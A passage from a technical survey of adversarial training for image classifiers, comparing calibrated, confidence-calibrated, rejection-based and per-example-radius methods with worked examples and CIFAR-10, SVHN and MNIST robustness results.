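The growing radius makes the largest difference, adding 5.5 points of clean accuracy and 2.9 points at 8/255. The perceptual penalty and the mixed target, both aimed at human perception, together add another 3.1 and 0.9 points, but they lower accuracy at 16/255 by 2.2 points. A lower score under GAMA-PGD could be desirable if some of its images look like another class. But accuracy also falls slightly under Square, whose perturbations Addepalli and colleagues count as oracle-invariant, so the two components do not improve robustness to label-preserving attacks at 16/255 in this experiment.

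### Calibrated Adversarial Training

In *Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021) try to keep training perturbations from crossing the human decision boundary. They define the calibrated robust error as the share of inputs for which some perturbation within the radius makes the network disagree with the oracle label of the perturbed image, whereas ordinary robust error uses the label of the original image. "Calibrated" here does not refer to confidence scores or surrogate losses.

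They present an upper bound on this error that resembles the TRADES bound but takes the worst case only over perturbations that keep the oracle label. As stated, the bound is false. Suppose the oracle label on a line changes from negative to positive at 0, every input is at 1, and the attacker can move it by 2. A network that gives every point a large positive score disagrees with the oracle at $-1$, so its calibrated robust error is 100%. With the hinge loss, the right side of the bound is zero, because the network is correct wherever the oracle label is still positive. The method is therefore best judged by its experiments.

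Each training step begins with an ordinary attack that produces a perturbation $\delta$. A second network takes the image and the perturbation and returns a mask $M$, with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel value. The training image is

$$x_{\mathrm{cali}} = x + M \odot \delta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. If the attack brightens a pixel value by 8 and the mask there is 0.25, the value rises by only 2. The classifier then minimises a clean cross-entropy, weighted towards images it finds difficult, plus a KL penalty on the change in its output between $x$ and $x_{\mathrm{cali}}$.

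The mask network minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_{\mathrm{cali}})\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) + \beta_1 L^{\mathrm{CE}}(x_{\mathrm{cali}}, y).$$

The first term keeps the effect of the attack, while the second favours images that the classifier still assigns to the original class. On MNIST, the learned masks leave most of the perturbation on the background and reduce it on the digit. This method adapts the perturbation pixel by pixel, whereas MMA training adapts one radius per image.

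The table shows results for an 18-layer network trained and tested on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of about 8/255. The C&W attack is PGD with a loss based on differences between logits, and the methods in the last two rows also use it in training.

| Training method | Clean | 100-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 83.0% | 51.9% | 50.9% |
| TRADES | 82.8% | 51.7% | 50.9% |
| Calibrated, PGD in training, $\beta_1 = 0.05$ | 84.1% | 54.9% | 50.8% |
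| Calibrated, C&W in training, $\beta_1 = 0.05$ | 84.2% | 54.5% | 51.3% |
| Calibrated, C&W in training, $\beta_1 = 0.3$ | 88.1% | 50.1% | 48.8% |

The robustness gain of about 3 points under PGD almost disappears under C&W, so PGD's weakness against these networks may explain much of it. A wider network did better, reaching 56.0% under C&W compared with 54.5% for TRADES. Huang and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results.

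A higher $\beta_1$ weakens the perturbations and raises clean accuracy, but lowering the weight $\beta$ on the KL penalty has nearly the same effect. With $\beta_1 = 0.3$ and $\beta = 5$, Huang and colleagues report 88.1% clean accuracy and 51.5% under 20-step PGD. They report 87.6% and 50.8% with $\beta_1 = 0.05$ and $\beta = 1$, so adjusting the mask has only a small advantage here.

They also raised the training radius from 8/255 to 12/255. Robust accuracy rose, and the sum of clean and robust accuracy fell less than with TRADES or fixed-radius training. On MNIST, increasing the training radius from 0.3 to 0.4 raised accuracy at a test radius of 0.3 from 95.0% to 96.2% for the version trained with C&W, while accuracy with TRADES fell from 92.9% to 91.6%. They did not test the method at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, so these results support training only at somewhat larger radii.

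### A network in place of a person

Both methods use the network being trained to determine whether a perturbation has changed the oracle label. Calibrated Adversarial Training treats a perturbation as acceptable if the classifier still predicts the original class. An ordinary adversarial example fails this test even when no person would notice the change, so the mask may weaken the perturbations that are most important for training. The opposite error is also possible, since a network that is insensitive to real changes may still classify an image as a frog after the perturbation has turned it into a deer.

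OA-AT has the same weakness in its mixed target. If the reference perturbation causes a wrong prediction without changing what a person sees, the target includes that error. Addepalli and colleagues limit this risk by using the mixed target only once the network is fairly robust, when its adversarial examples tend to resemble the class it predicts, and by giving the perturbed prediction a weight of at most 0.2. The perceptual distance is also computed from the network, so it can misjudge similarity because of the same flaws that cause the network's wrong predictions.

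Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance measure would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a distance always placed images with the same oracle label closer together than images with different ones, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every image correctly, by choosing the nearest example. An imperfect distance can still be useful, but someone has to check it against human judgement. Addepalli and colleagues show example images for visual inspection, and Huang and colleagues show masks and perturbed digits. Asking people to label CIFAR-10 images perturbed at 16/255 by GAMA-PGD and Square would show how many of each attack's successes are genuine errors by the network.

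## Lowering confidence on perturbed images and rejecting them

When a perturbation is large enough to make the right label doubtful, a classifier could reject the image instead of choosing between the old label and a new one. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) trains a network to become less confident as the perturbation grows. At test time, the classifier rejects any image for which its confidence, the highest softmax probability, is below a threshold.

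### The target distribution and the training attack

Half of each training batch consists of clean images, with the usual cross-entropy. The other half consists of perturbed images, and the network must match a target distribution $\tilde y$ over the $K$ classes:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_k \tilde y_k \log p_k(x+\delta)\Big], \qquad \tilde y_k = \lambda(\delta)\,\mathbf{1}\{k=y\} + \frac{1-\lambda(\delta)}{K}.$$

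The transition function $\lambda$ falls from 1 on the clean image to 0 at the training radius $\varepsilon$:

$$\lambda(\delta) = \Big(1-\min\big(1, \|\delta\|_\infty/\varepsilon\big)\Big)^{\rho}.$$

Stutz and colleagues set $\rho = 10$, which makes the fall very steep. For an image from a ten-class dataset, the targets are:

| Perturbation size | $\lambda$ | True class | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
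| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| One tenth of the training radius | 0.349 | 41.4% | 6.5% |
| Half the training radius | 0.001 | 10.1% | 9.99% |
| Full training radius | 0 | 10% | 10% |

With $\rho = 1$, the true class would still have a target of 55% at half the radius.

At the full training radius, the loss reaches its minimum of 2.30 when all ten class probabilities are equal. A network that gives the true class 90% and splits the rest evenly has a loss of 4.06. At this radius, the objective therefore penalises the confident correct answers that fixed-radius training rewards.

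The training attack also differs from the usual one. PGD on the cross-entropy lowers the probability of the true class. If the network responds to perturbations by becoming unsure, this attack mostly finds images that the classifier would reject anyway. Stutz and colleagues instead maximise the probability of the most probable wrong class,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{k\neq y}\; p_k(x+\delta),$$

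using 40 steps of PGD during training.

### The argument for larger perturbations

Fixed-radius training requires a confident label up to the training radius and nothing beyond it, and adversarial examples often lie just outside. Stutz and colleagues argue that a confident label is hard to extend meaningfully any further. On a straight line from a picture of a 2 to a picture of a 7, for example, the label has to change somewhere, whereas equal probabilities can hold everywhere between the two digits. The steep transition to equal probabilities also makes the network's output almost flat near the training radius, so its confidence is less likely to rise again just past it.

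Some of their tests support this. The confidence-calibrated network's probabilities were nearly equal on images between a 2 and a 7 from the MNIST test set, while a fixed-radius network stayed confident throughout. They also searched within the training radius of random noise for images that the networks would accept. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the confidence-calibrated networks accepted none of the resulting images, and the fixed-radius networks accepted at least 72.5%.

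However, the loss does not constrain the network's output on images beyond the training radius, so the argument depends on how networks happen to generalise. It also assumes that training succeeds in lowering confidence inside the radius. If an attacker can find confident errors there, the network has no uniformly low confidence to extend to larger perturbations.

Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical example where they say their method achieves both accuracy and robustness but fixed-radius training cannot. The example has two inputs, 0 and $\varepsilon$, with different labels. An attacker can turn either input into the other, so fixed-radius training uses both labels at both points. If the inputs are equally common, this results in a 50% error on clean inputs.

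Confidence-calibrated training uses the input $\varepsilon$ equally often as a clean example and as a perturbed copy of the other input, 0. The target for $\varepsilon$'s own label is 100% in the first case and 50% in the second, so the network learns to give that label 75% confidence. The same happens at 0, so the network makes no clean errors. But an attacker who moves 0 to $\varepsilon$ also gets the wrong label with 75% confidence, so no threshold can reject the attack and still accept clean inputs. In this example, the method therefore improves clean accuracy but not robustness.

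### Thresholded robust error

Stutz and colleagues use 1,000 held-out test images, and no adversarial examples, to choose the threshold $\tau$ so that the classifier accepts at least 99% of the clean images it labels correctly. On SVHN, the threshold for the confidence-calibrated network was about 0.6.

Let $c(x)$ be the network's confidence and $f(x)$ its predicted class. The thresholded robust error is

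$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_n \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\; c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_n+\delta)\neq y_n\}}{\sum_n \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau\}}.$$

The numerator counts the images for which the classifier accepts and misclassifies some version within the radius. The denominator counts the images for which it accepts any version. Suppose that, out of 100 images, the classifier rejects every version of 3 and accepts a wrong version of 30. The error is then 30/97, or 31%. The other 67 images count as successes for the classifier, whether an attack achieves nothing or causes a rejection that leaves the user without an answer.

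Subtracting this error from 100% therefore doesn't give ordinary robust accuracy, which requires the correct label for every perturbed image. Setting $\tau = 0$ gives the ordinary robust error, which can be much higher. Under the high-confidence attack at a radius of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the confidence-calibrated network had an error of 63.0% with the threshold and 95.0% without it. For fixed-radius training, the errors were 60.9% and 61.3%.

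*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a rejecting classifier robust at radius $\varepsilon$ can be converted into an ordinary classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$. This suggests that it is fairer to compare a rejecting classifier at $\varepsilon$ with an ordinary one at $\varepsilon/2$. Given an image perturbed by at most $\varepsilon/2$, the converted classifier searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for an image that the rejecting classifier accepts. The search succeeds because the clean original is in that range and is accepted. Any image it finds lies within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so the accepted label is correct.

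The search is far too slow to use, but the theorem is useful for checking published claims. Tramèr found that the results reported for 12 of 14 detection methods implied an ordinary classifier much more robust than any known. The theorem also suggests comparing a rejecting classifier's results at 8/255 with ordinary robust accuracy at 4/255, which was 67.7% for Ding and colleagues' fixed-radius network.

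### Results in 2020

The table gives the thresholded robust errors that Stutz and colleagues measured on 1,000 test images, so lower is better. Every method could reject images, using a threshold chosen the same way. The smaller radius for each dataset is the training radius, and 0.03 and 0.06 are slightly below 8/255 and 16/255.

| Training method | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.4 | SVHN, 0.03 | SVHN, 0.06 | CIFAR-10, 0.03 | CIFAR-10, 0.06 |
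|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 1.7% | 100.0% | 48.3% | 87.1% | 59.9% | 90.3% |
| Fixed radius, half clean images | 1.7% | 100.0% | 56.0% | 88.4% | 62.7% | 93.7% |
| TRADES | 4.0% | 99.9% | – | – | 43.5% | 81.0% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 7.4% | 11.9% | 39.1% | 53.1% | 68.4% | 92.4% |

On MNIST and SVHN, confidence-calibrated training has by far the lowest error at the larger radius. On CIFAR-10, it has the highest error at the training radius, and at twice that radius it does about as well as fixed-radius training. The argument's second premise fails on CIFAR-10 because, for most images, attackers can find perturbations within the training radius that cause errors the model doesn't reject. Rejecting up to 2% of correctly classified clean images hardly helps, lowering the error at 0.03 only to 67.9%.

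TRADES used a much larger network on CIFAR-10, with about 46 million weights against 4.3 million. Size may explain much of its lead, because the larger fixed-radius network of Mądry and colleagues had an error of 45.1% at a perturbation size of 0.03, compared with 59.9% for the small one.

Confidence-calibrated training preserved most of the clean accuracy of ordinary training. Before rejection, its clean error on CIFAR-10 was 10.1%, compared with 8.3% for ordinary training and 19.4% for fixed-radius training. It also had a lower error than TRADES (52.2% against 70.9%) under l2 attacks of size 2, which neither method used in training.

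### Attacks that aim at confident errors

An attack on a classifier that can reject inputs succeeds only if the classifier accepts an input and misclassifies it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and concluded that detection was much harder than researchers had thought. Many of the methods failed even against attackers who didn't know which detector was in use.

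Stutz and colleagues addressed this problem with an evaluation attack that maximises the confidence of a wrong class for 1,000 steps. The attack uses what they call backtracking: it keeps a step only if the confidence rises, and otherwise reduces the step size. They also used gradient-free attacks and kept the most confident error found for each image.

The number of steps, backtracking and the starting point all greatly affected the measured error on SVHN. Starting from the clean image, the attack produced a thresholded error of 5.0% after 200 steps and 22.8% after 1,000. Without backtracking, the error was 2.6% after 300 steps. With a random starting point, it was 5.2% after 2,000 steps. A likely reason is that training makes the output nearly flat away from the clean image, so the gradient there gives an attack little guidance.

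Combining attacks also raised the measured error far more for the confidence-calibrated network. The best single attack gave an SVHN error of 23.6%, while all seven attacks with their 84 restarts gave 39.1%. For the fixed-radius network trained on half clean images, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take this as a sign that their network is harder to attack. It also suggests that the attacks were still missing many adversarial examples.

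In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) confirmed this with a stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn, tries several step sizes and keeps the most confident result. They retrained the confidence-calibrated networks and compared their attack with the one using backtracking. The table shows accuracy, counting a rejected perturbed image as a success and a rejected clean image as an error.

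| Dataset and test radius | Attack with backtracking | Attack on each wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.5% | 83.2% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 64.1% | 45.3% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% |

The apparent robustness at 16/255 on SVHN and CIFAR-10 almost disappears. Real images of another class are probably not the cause, since the closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 54/255 apart. The network must be confident about many images that lie between the classes, where its confidence should be low according to the argument. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, also from 2023, still says that confidence-calibrated networks reliably reject perturbed inputs, which these results contradict for SVHN and CIFAR-10.

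On MNIST, the low confidence extends from perturbations of 0.3 to 0.4, where fixed-radius training and TRADES at 0.3 both have 0% accuracy even with rejection. But training with a larger radius works at least as well at 0.4. Ding and colleagues' network, trained at 0.45 with a warm-up, had 87.3% accuracy there under their attacks, without the option to reject images.

### The cost of rejection and later methods

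Counting every rejection of a perturbed image as a success ignores the harm an attacker can do by causing rejections. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and then needs a person to intervene. Their confidence-calibrated MNIST network rejected only 1.8% of clean images, yet for 99.3% of test images it rejected at least one version perturbed by no more than 0.02.

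They also measured the error when counting it as a mistake to reject an image perturbed by up to 5% of the test radius. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised the error of confidence-calibrated training from 72.3% to 100%, while the error of TRADES with a confidence threshold stayed at 50.0%. The increase for confidence-calibrated training was likely, because its target for the true class falls steeply as the perturbation grows. The target is down to 64% at 5% of the training radius, which is less than half a brightness level, and to 34% at one full level.

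Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, describe a different weakness of confidence-calibrated training. It controls the probability of the true class, but at test time the classifier uses the highest probability, which may belong to a wrong class. They train an additional output that corrects the confidence towards the probability of the true class.

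Chen and colleagues propose consistent prediction-based rejection, which runs PGD within a small radius of each test image and rejects the image if the predicted class changes, regardless of confidence. Suppose the attacker's limit is 8/255, the small radius is 2/255 and an image has a margin of 6.5/255. The attacker can cross the decision boundary, but every misclassified version within the limit has a correctly classified image within 2/255 of it, so an exact search would reject it. In effect, the image needs a margin of just over 6/255 instead of 8/255.

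The table compares these methods by the same accuracy measure as before. Chen and colleagues set each threshold, or the small radius, to reject about 5% of correctly classified clean images on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and about 1% on MNIST.

| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.4 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius, confidence threshold | 91.6% | 0.0% | 46.1% | 11.8% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
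| TRADES, confidence threshold | 94.0% | 0.0% | 52.9% | 12.6% | 50.0% | 15.1% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 83.2% | 75.5% | 45.3% | 5.5% | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| Corrected confidence | 91.2% | 0.0% | 44.8% | 11.5% | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| Fixed radius, consistent prediction | 96.1% | 90.4% | 55.8% | 14.7% | 56.7% | 17.1% |
| TRADES, consistent prediction | 95.8% | 86.7% | 62.0% | 18.7% | 57.1% | 21.9% |

On CIFAR-10, TRADES without rejection scores 48.7% at 8/255 and 15.2% at 16/255. Adding a confidence threshold barely improves these scores, while rejecting inconsistent predictions raises them by 8.4 and 6.7 points. Checking consistency takes 10 PGD steps for every image at test time, and an attacker must find an error that persists through those steps. Chen and colleagues designed an attack to find such errors. It lowered the score at 8/255 to 57.2%, compared with 61.5% under AutoAttack alone. AutoAttack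 searches for any misclassification, so it can overestimate the robustness of a classifier that rejects images.

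## Combining per-example radii with calibrated losses

One way to extend TRADES is to keep its calibrated loss but give each image its own training radius, as MMA training does. Ding and colleagues suggested this when they compared the two methods. They described a calibrated loss and margin-based radii as progress in orthogonal directions, but they did not write down a combined objective.

### A candidate objective

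The simplest combination replaces the shared radius in TRADES with each image's estimated margin $d_i$, up to the ceiling $d_{\max}$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[-\log p_{y_i}(x_i) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x_i\|\le r_i} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_i)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big], \qquad r_i = \min(d_i, d_{\max}).$$

This objective is an illustration, and none of the published methods discussed below uses exactly this form. As in MMA training, each update would hold the radii fixed, and a new margin search would then revise them. But MMA training drops the loss on the perturbed image once the margin reaches $d_{\max}$, while this objective keeps a penalty at that radius.

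The table compares ordinary TRADES at 8/255 with the combined objective at $d_{\max}$ = 16/255, both with $\beta = 6$, for a two-class network and two images with margins of 3/255 and 20/255. We assume that the network gives the true class 88% probability on both clean images, a lead of 2 in the logits, and that this lead falls steadily to zero as the perturbation grows to the image's margin.

| Image and objective | Radius | True-class probability after the attack | Penalty |
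|---|---|---|---|
| Margin 3/255, TRADES | 8/255 | 3% | 15.6 |
| Margin 3/255, combined | 3/255 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Margin 20/255, TRADES | 8/255 | 77% | 0.2 |
| Margin 20/255, combined | 16/255 | 60% | 1.2 |

In TRADES, the penalty on the fragile image is more than 60 times the penalty on the robust one, but with individual radii it is less than twice as large. At a shared radius of 16/255, the TRADES penalty on the fragile image would be 43.6, so individual radii might allow training for large perturbations without a few fragile images dominating the loss.

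### Where the two methods conflict

With per-example radii, the bound that motivated TRADES still holds, but it no longer gives any guarantee of robust accuracy at 8/255 or any other fixed radius. The bound limits the share of images whose predicted class changes within the training radius. If no radius exceeds the image's own margin, that share is zero by definition, even for a fragile network with tiny margins.

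Any gain in robustness would have to come from the mechanism behind MMA training, in which lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point moves the boundary away. The KL penalty can also fall without the boundary moving. In the example, halving all the logits leaves the fragile image's margin at 3/255 but lowers its total loss from 2.1 to 1.0, because the clean prediction becomes less confident and so closer to the 50% prediction at the boundary. MMA training avoids this because the cross-entropy at that boundary point is $\log 2$ at any scale of the logits.

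One remedy is to treat the clean prediction as a fixed target when computing the gradient. In a two-class network, the gradient of the KL penalty at the boundary point, taken with respect to the true-class logit's lead over the other logit, then has magnitude $\beta(p_y - \tfrac12)$, where $p_y$ is the true-class probability on the clean image. This gradient is about five times as large for an image with $p_y = 0.88$ as for one with $p_y = 0.575$. The KL penalty would therefore have a weaker effect on the images the network is least sure about, whereas in MMA training the corresponding gradient has magnitude 1/2 for every image.

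With more than two classes, the perturbation that maximises the KL divergence can differ from the shortest one that changes the label. Suppose a network classifies a clean picture as 60% cat, 39% dog and 1% ship. The shortest successful perturbation brings cat and dog to a tie at 49.5% each, with a divergence of 0.02. Another perturbation of the same size raises ship to 20% and lowers cat and dog proportionally. The network still predicts cat, but the divergence is 0.18. The KL attack would produce the ship perturbation, and reducing its effect need not move the boundary between cat and dog.

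Using the shortest successful perturbation in the penalty would solve that problem, but the penalty would no longer measure the largest change in output within the radius. Running both searches would keep both properties but require more computation. With the original CIFAR-10 settings, each image would need 20 PGD steps and a bisection.

TRADES smooths the output around every image, whereas the combined objective would apply only the clean cross-entropy to misclassified images, as MMA training does. That may make mistakes easier to correct, since the KL penalty resists even changes towards the right label. But the margin depends on the true label, so the combined objective could not use unlabelled images as TRADES can.

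Both $\beta$ and $d_{\max}$ affect the balance between robustness and clean accuracy. Raising $d_{\max}$ from 16/255 to 20/255 in the example increases the penalty on the robust image from 1.2 to 2.0 and leaves the fragile image's penalty unchanged, while raising $\beta$ increases both penalties by the same factor. An experimenter would have to tune the two together and compare the result with TRADES at several values of $\beta$. Otherwise, an apparent gain might only be a different point on the same trade-off.

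### Stopping the attack early

Friendly adversarial training for TRADES, from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, uses the same perturbation limit for every example but varies the number of attack steps. PGD still increases the KL divergence, but the algorithm checks the predicted class before each step. Once the prediction is wrong, the attack takes $\tau$ more steps, usually between 0 and 3, and stops. If $\tau$ is zero, an image that the network already misclassifies receives only the small starting noise, so its KL penalty nearly disappears, as it would in the combined objective.

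The idea is to train on the least harmful of the perturbed images that the network clearly gets wrong. Such images lie just past the boundary, close to the points that MMA training uses. Stopping the attack early also saves computation, especially at the start of training, when most attacks succeed quickly.

The exact loss is somewhat unclear because the paper's formula for the TRADES version uses the cross-entropy on the clean image, while its algorithm listing uses the cross-entropy on the perturbed image.

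The table shows its CIFAR-10 results for a WRN-34-10 network at a test radius of about 8/255, under PGD and the logit-based C&W attack.

| Training method | Clean | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, $\beta$ = 6 | 84.9% | 56.6% | 54.5% |
| Early stopping, limit of 8/255 | 86.6% | 56.0% | 54.3% |
| Early stopping, limit of 16/255 | 84.4% | 57.1% | 54.4% |

With a limit of 8/255, early stopping raises clean accuracy by 1.7 points and slightly lowers robust accuracy. The higher limit lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy under PGD, but not under C&W. Neither version is clearly more robust than TRADES.

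The result at 16/255 is still notable. Doubling the training radius of ordinary TRADES lowered accuracy at 8/255 by 14 points in Addepalli and colleagues' smaller network, but doubling the limit with early stopping caused no such drop.

The same paper tested networks at 16/255 with 20-step PGD. For friendly training without the TRADES loss, a larger training limit gave better accuracy at that test radius. But accuracy under C&W was poor once the training limit passed about 0.075 (19/255), so part of the benefit of large limits may be specific to PGD.

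In *One Size Does NOT Fit All*, Yang and Xu tested the version without the TRADES loss under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.031. Compared with fixed-radius training, it raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.7% to 88.3% and lowered robust accuracy only slightly, from 43.7% to 43.3%.

Yang and Xu also measured the l-infinity size of the training perturbations. To their surprise, the perturbations from friendly training were at the limit, just like those from ordinary PGD. The way the attack starts may explain this. The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest of 3,072 changes, so if the attack starts from uniform noise, at least one change is almost certain to be close to the limit already. Friendly training therefore adapts the strength of the attack to each image more than it adapts the radius.

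### Radii from a second classifier

Yang and Xu's own method, data-adaptive adversarial training, does change the radius. It adds a second classifier that uses the same learned features as the main one but trains only on clean images. They call it a calibration network, a name unrelated to calibrated losses. After each attack, this classifier measures how far the perturbed image $x_i'$ has gone into another class:

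$$s_i = \max_k q_k(x_i') - q_{y_i}(x_i'),$$

where $q$ is its softmax output, with the logits divided by 2 to make it less extreme. The radius for the next pass through the data is

$$\varepsilon_i^{\text{new}} = \min\big(\varepsilon,\; \tfrac{\rho}{s_i}\,\varepsilon_i\big),$$

so it shrinks whenever the wrong class leads by more than $\rho$.

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.2 and the current radius is 8/255. If the second classifier gives the perturbed image 60% for a wrong class and 20% for the true class, the wrong class's lead is $s_i = 0.4$. This exceeds $\rho$, so the radius halves to 4/255. If the lead at 4/255 is only 0.1, the radius doubles back to 8/255, which is the upper limit. The rule moves the radius towards a value that puts the perturbed image slightly past the second classifier's boundary. For an image that this classifier confidently misclassifies before any attack, the radius shrinks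 towards zero, much as in MMA training.

Yang and Xu argue that a shared radius lowers clean accuracy because it pushes fragile images deep into other classes. They support this with an example of two Gaussian classes with the same elongated shape. In their result, adversarial training produces a classifier that ignores this shape and makes more errors on clean data. However, their formula for this classifier does not contain the radius, so it cannot show that a smaller radius would help.

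The experiments are more informative. They combined the rule with TRADES and with MART, a related method from 2020. MART applies a classification loss to the perturbed image and multiplies the KL penalty by $1-p_y(x)$, which concentrates the penalty on images that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. The networks had 18 layers, and the test radius was 0.031.

| Dataset and method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
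|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 82.0% | 53.7% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with adaptive radii | 83.6% | 54.6% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 80.7% | 53.9% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10, MART with adaptive radii | 83.9% | 54.0% | 49.8% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 89.0% | 57.4% | 50.8% |
| SVHN, TRADES with adaptive radii | 90.3% | 58.6% | 50.6% |
| SVHN, MART | 89.9% | 58.0% | 50.1% |
| SVHN, MART with adaptive radii | 92.2% | 59.7% | 50.7% |

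Clean accuracy rises by 1.3 to 3.2 points in every pair. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy changes by −0.2 to +0.6 points. On SVHN, TRADES gains 1.2 points of robust accuracy under PGD but has no gain under AutoAttack.

The individual radii may not be the only reason for the method's clean accuracy. Yang and Xu also raise $\rho$ during training, from 0.05 to 0.2 and then 0.3, so training begins with mild perturbations for all images. They attribute the method's robustness to this schedule, which resembles a radius warm-up.

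Because the radius cannot exceed $\varepsilon$, the method shrinks perturbations for fragile images but does not enlarge them for robust ones. Yang and Xu tried raising the limit by 25% in the version without the KL penalty. Accuracy under PGD at 0.031 rose from 48.9% to 51.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 88.3% to 86.9%. They tested neither version at a larger radius, where the higher limit would probably matter most.

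### Radii from the network's confidence

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, set the radius from the clean prediction, which avoids a search for the boundary. Their main rule is

$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{8}{255}\exp\Big(\alpha\big[p_{y_i}(x_i) - \max_{k\neq y_i} p_k(x_i)\big]\Big).$$

The bracketed term is the predicted probability of the true class minus that of the most likely other class, so it ranges from $-1$ to 1. With $\alpha = 0.42$, the value used for TRADES on CIFAR-10, the radius could range from 5.3/255 for a confidently wrong prediction to 12.2/255 for a confidently correct one. The radii observed in training ranged from 5.7/255 to 12.0/255.

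This gap measures confidence rather than distance. In the example with margins of 3/255 and 20/255, both images have a true-class probability of 88%, so both would receive a radius of 11/255. Training would then perturb the fragile image well beyond its boundary, which MMA training is designed to avoid. A misclassified image also keeps a substantial radius, unlike in MMA training.

Fakorede and colleagues justify the rule with a theorem that an attack of a given size raises the loss more for images with a higher clean loss. They argue that confidently classified images therefore need larger perturbations to be useful in training. The proof assumes that a higher loss always comes with a larger gradient with respect to the image. The two example images contradict this assumption, since they have the same clean loss but one's lead falls almost seven times as fast as the other's.

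An alternative rule replaces the gap with the spread of the class probabilities around that of the true class:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac1K\textstyle\sum_k (p_k - p_y)^2}.$$

This quantity is never negative, so every radius is at least 8/255. Oddly, with ten classes and $\alpha = 0.5$, an image that the network assigns to a wrong class with certainty has a larger radius (9.4/255) than an image with equal probabilities for all classes (8/255).

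Both rules take effect only after 80 of the 110 epochs. Until then, all images have a radius of 4/255. The table shows results with the gap-based rule for a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 at a test radius of 8/255, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 86.2% | 56.1% | 51.9% |
| Fixed-radius loss with individual radii | 86.8% | 59.2% | 54.2% |
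| TRADES | 84.7% | 56.3% | 53.1% |
| TRADES with individual radii | 86.1% | 59.1% | 54.4% |
| MART | 84.2% | 58.1% | 51.1% |
| MART with individual radii | 85.7% | 60.7% | 53.8% |

TRADES gains 2.8 points under PGD and 1.3 under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy also improves. With a smaller network, its AutoAttack accuracy rose by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10, 3.7 on SVHN and 1.3 on Tiny-ImageNet. Of the hybrids with a KL penalty, this one has the best evidence of improved robustness.

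It is less clear that individual radii produce the improvement. Fakorede and colleagues varied $\alpha$ for TRADES, and their results make it possible to separate the rule from the change in schedule:

| Version of TRADES | Range of possible radii | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8/255 for all images | 84.7% | 53.1% |
| $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 7.2/255 to 8.8/255 | 86.8% | 53.8% |
| $\alpha$ = 0.42 | 5.3/255 to 12.2/255 | 86.1% | 54.4% |
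| $\alpha$ = 0.85 | 3.4/255 to 18.7/255 | 84.4% | 54.1% |

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the radii are nearly uniform, yet this version has all of the gain in clean accuracy and about half of the gain in robustness. The likely cause is the long first phase at 4/255. Spreading the radii further, up to $\alpha = 0.42$, adds 0.6 points of robustness but lowers clean accuracy by 0.7 points.

Even that remaining gain could come from a larger average radius, because most training images have a positive gap and therefore a radius above 8/255. The researchers did not run the control that would test this, which is TRADES with the same first phase followed by a shared radius of about 10/255. They did test the rule without the first phase for the fixed-radius loss. AutoAttack accuracy rose by 2.0 points and clean accuracy fell by 1.8, so the individual radii alone traded clean accuracy for robustness there too.

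Fakorede and colleagues also tested other perturbation sizes, but only with 20-step PGD. The rule raised the accuracy of TRADES from 64.2% to 65.8% at 6/255, from 51.9% to 53.6% at 10/255 and from 48.2% to 50.1% at 12/255. The gains are consistent, but the accuracy at 12/255 is hard to believe. Ding and colleagues measured 33.0% for a TRADES network of the same architecture at that radius, and Xu and colleagues measured 36.7% under AutoAttack for one they trained themselves. All three networks have similar accuracy at 8/255. The attack was probably too weak at the larger radii, so the 1.9-point gain at 12/255 is poor evidence about large perturbations.

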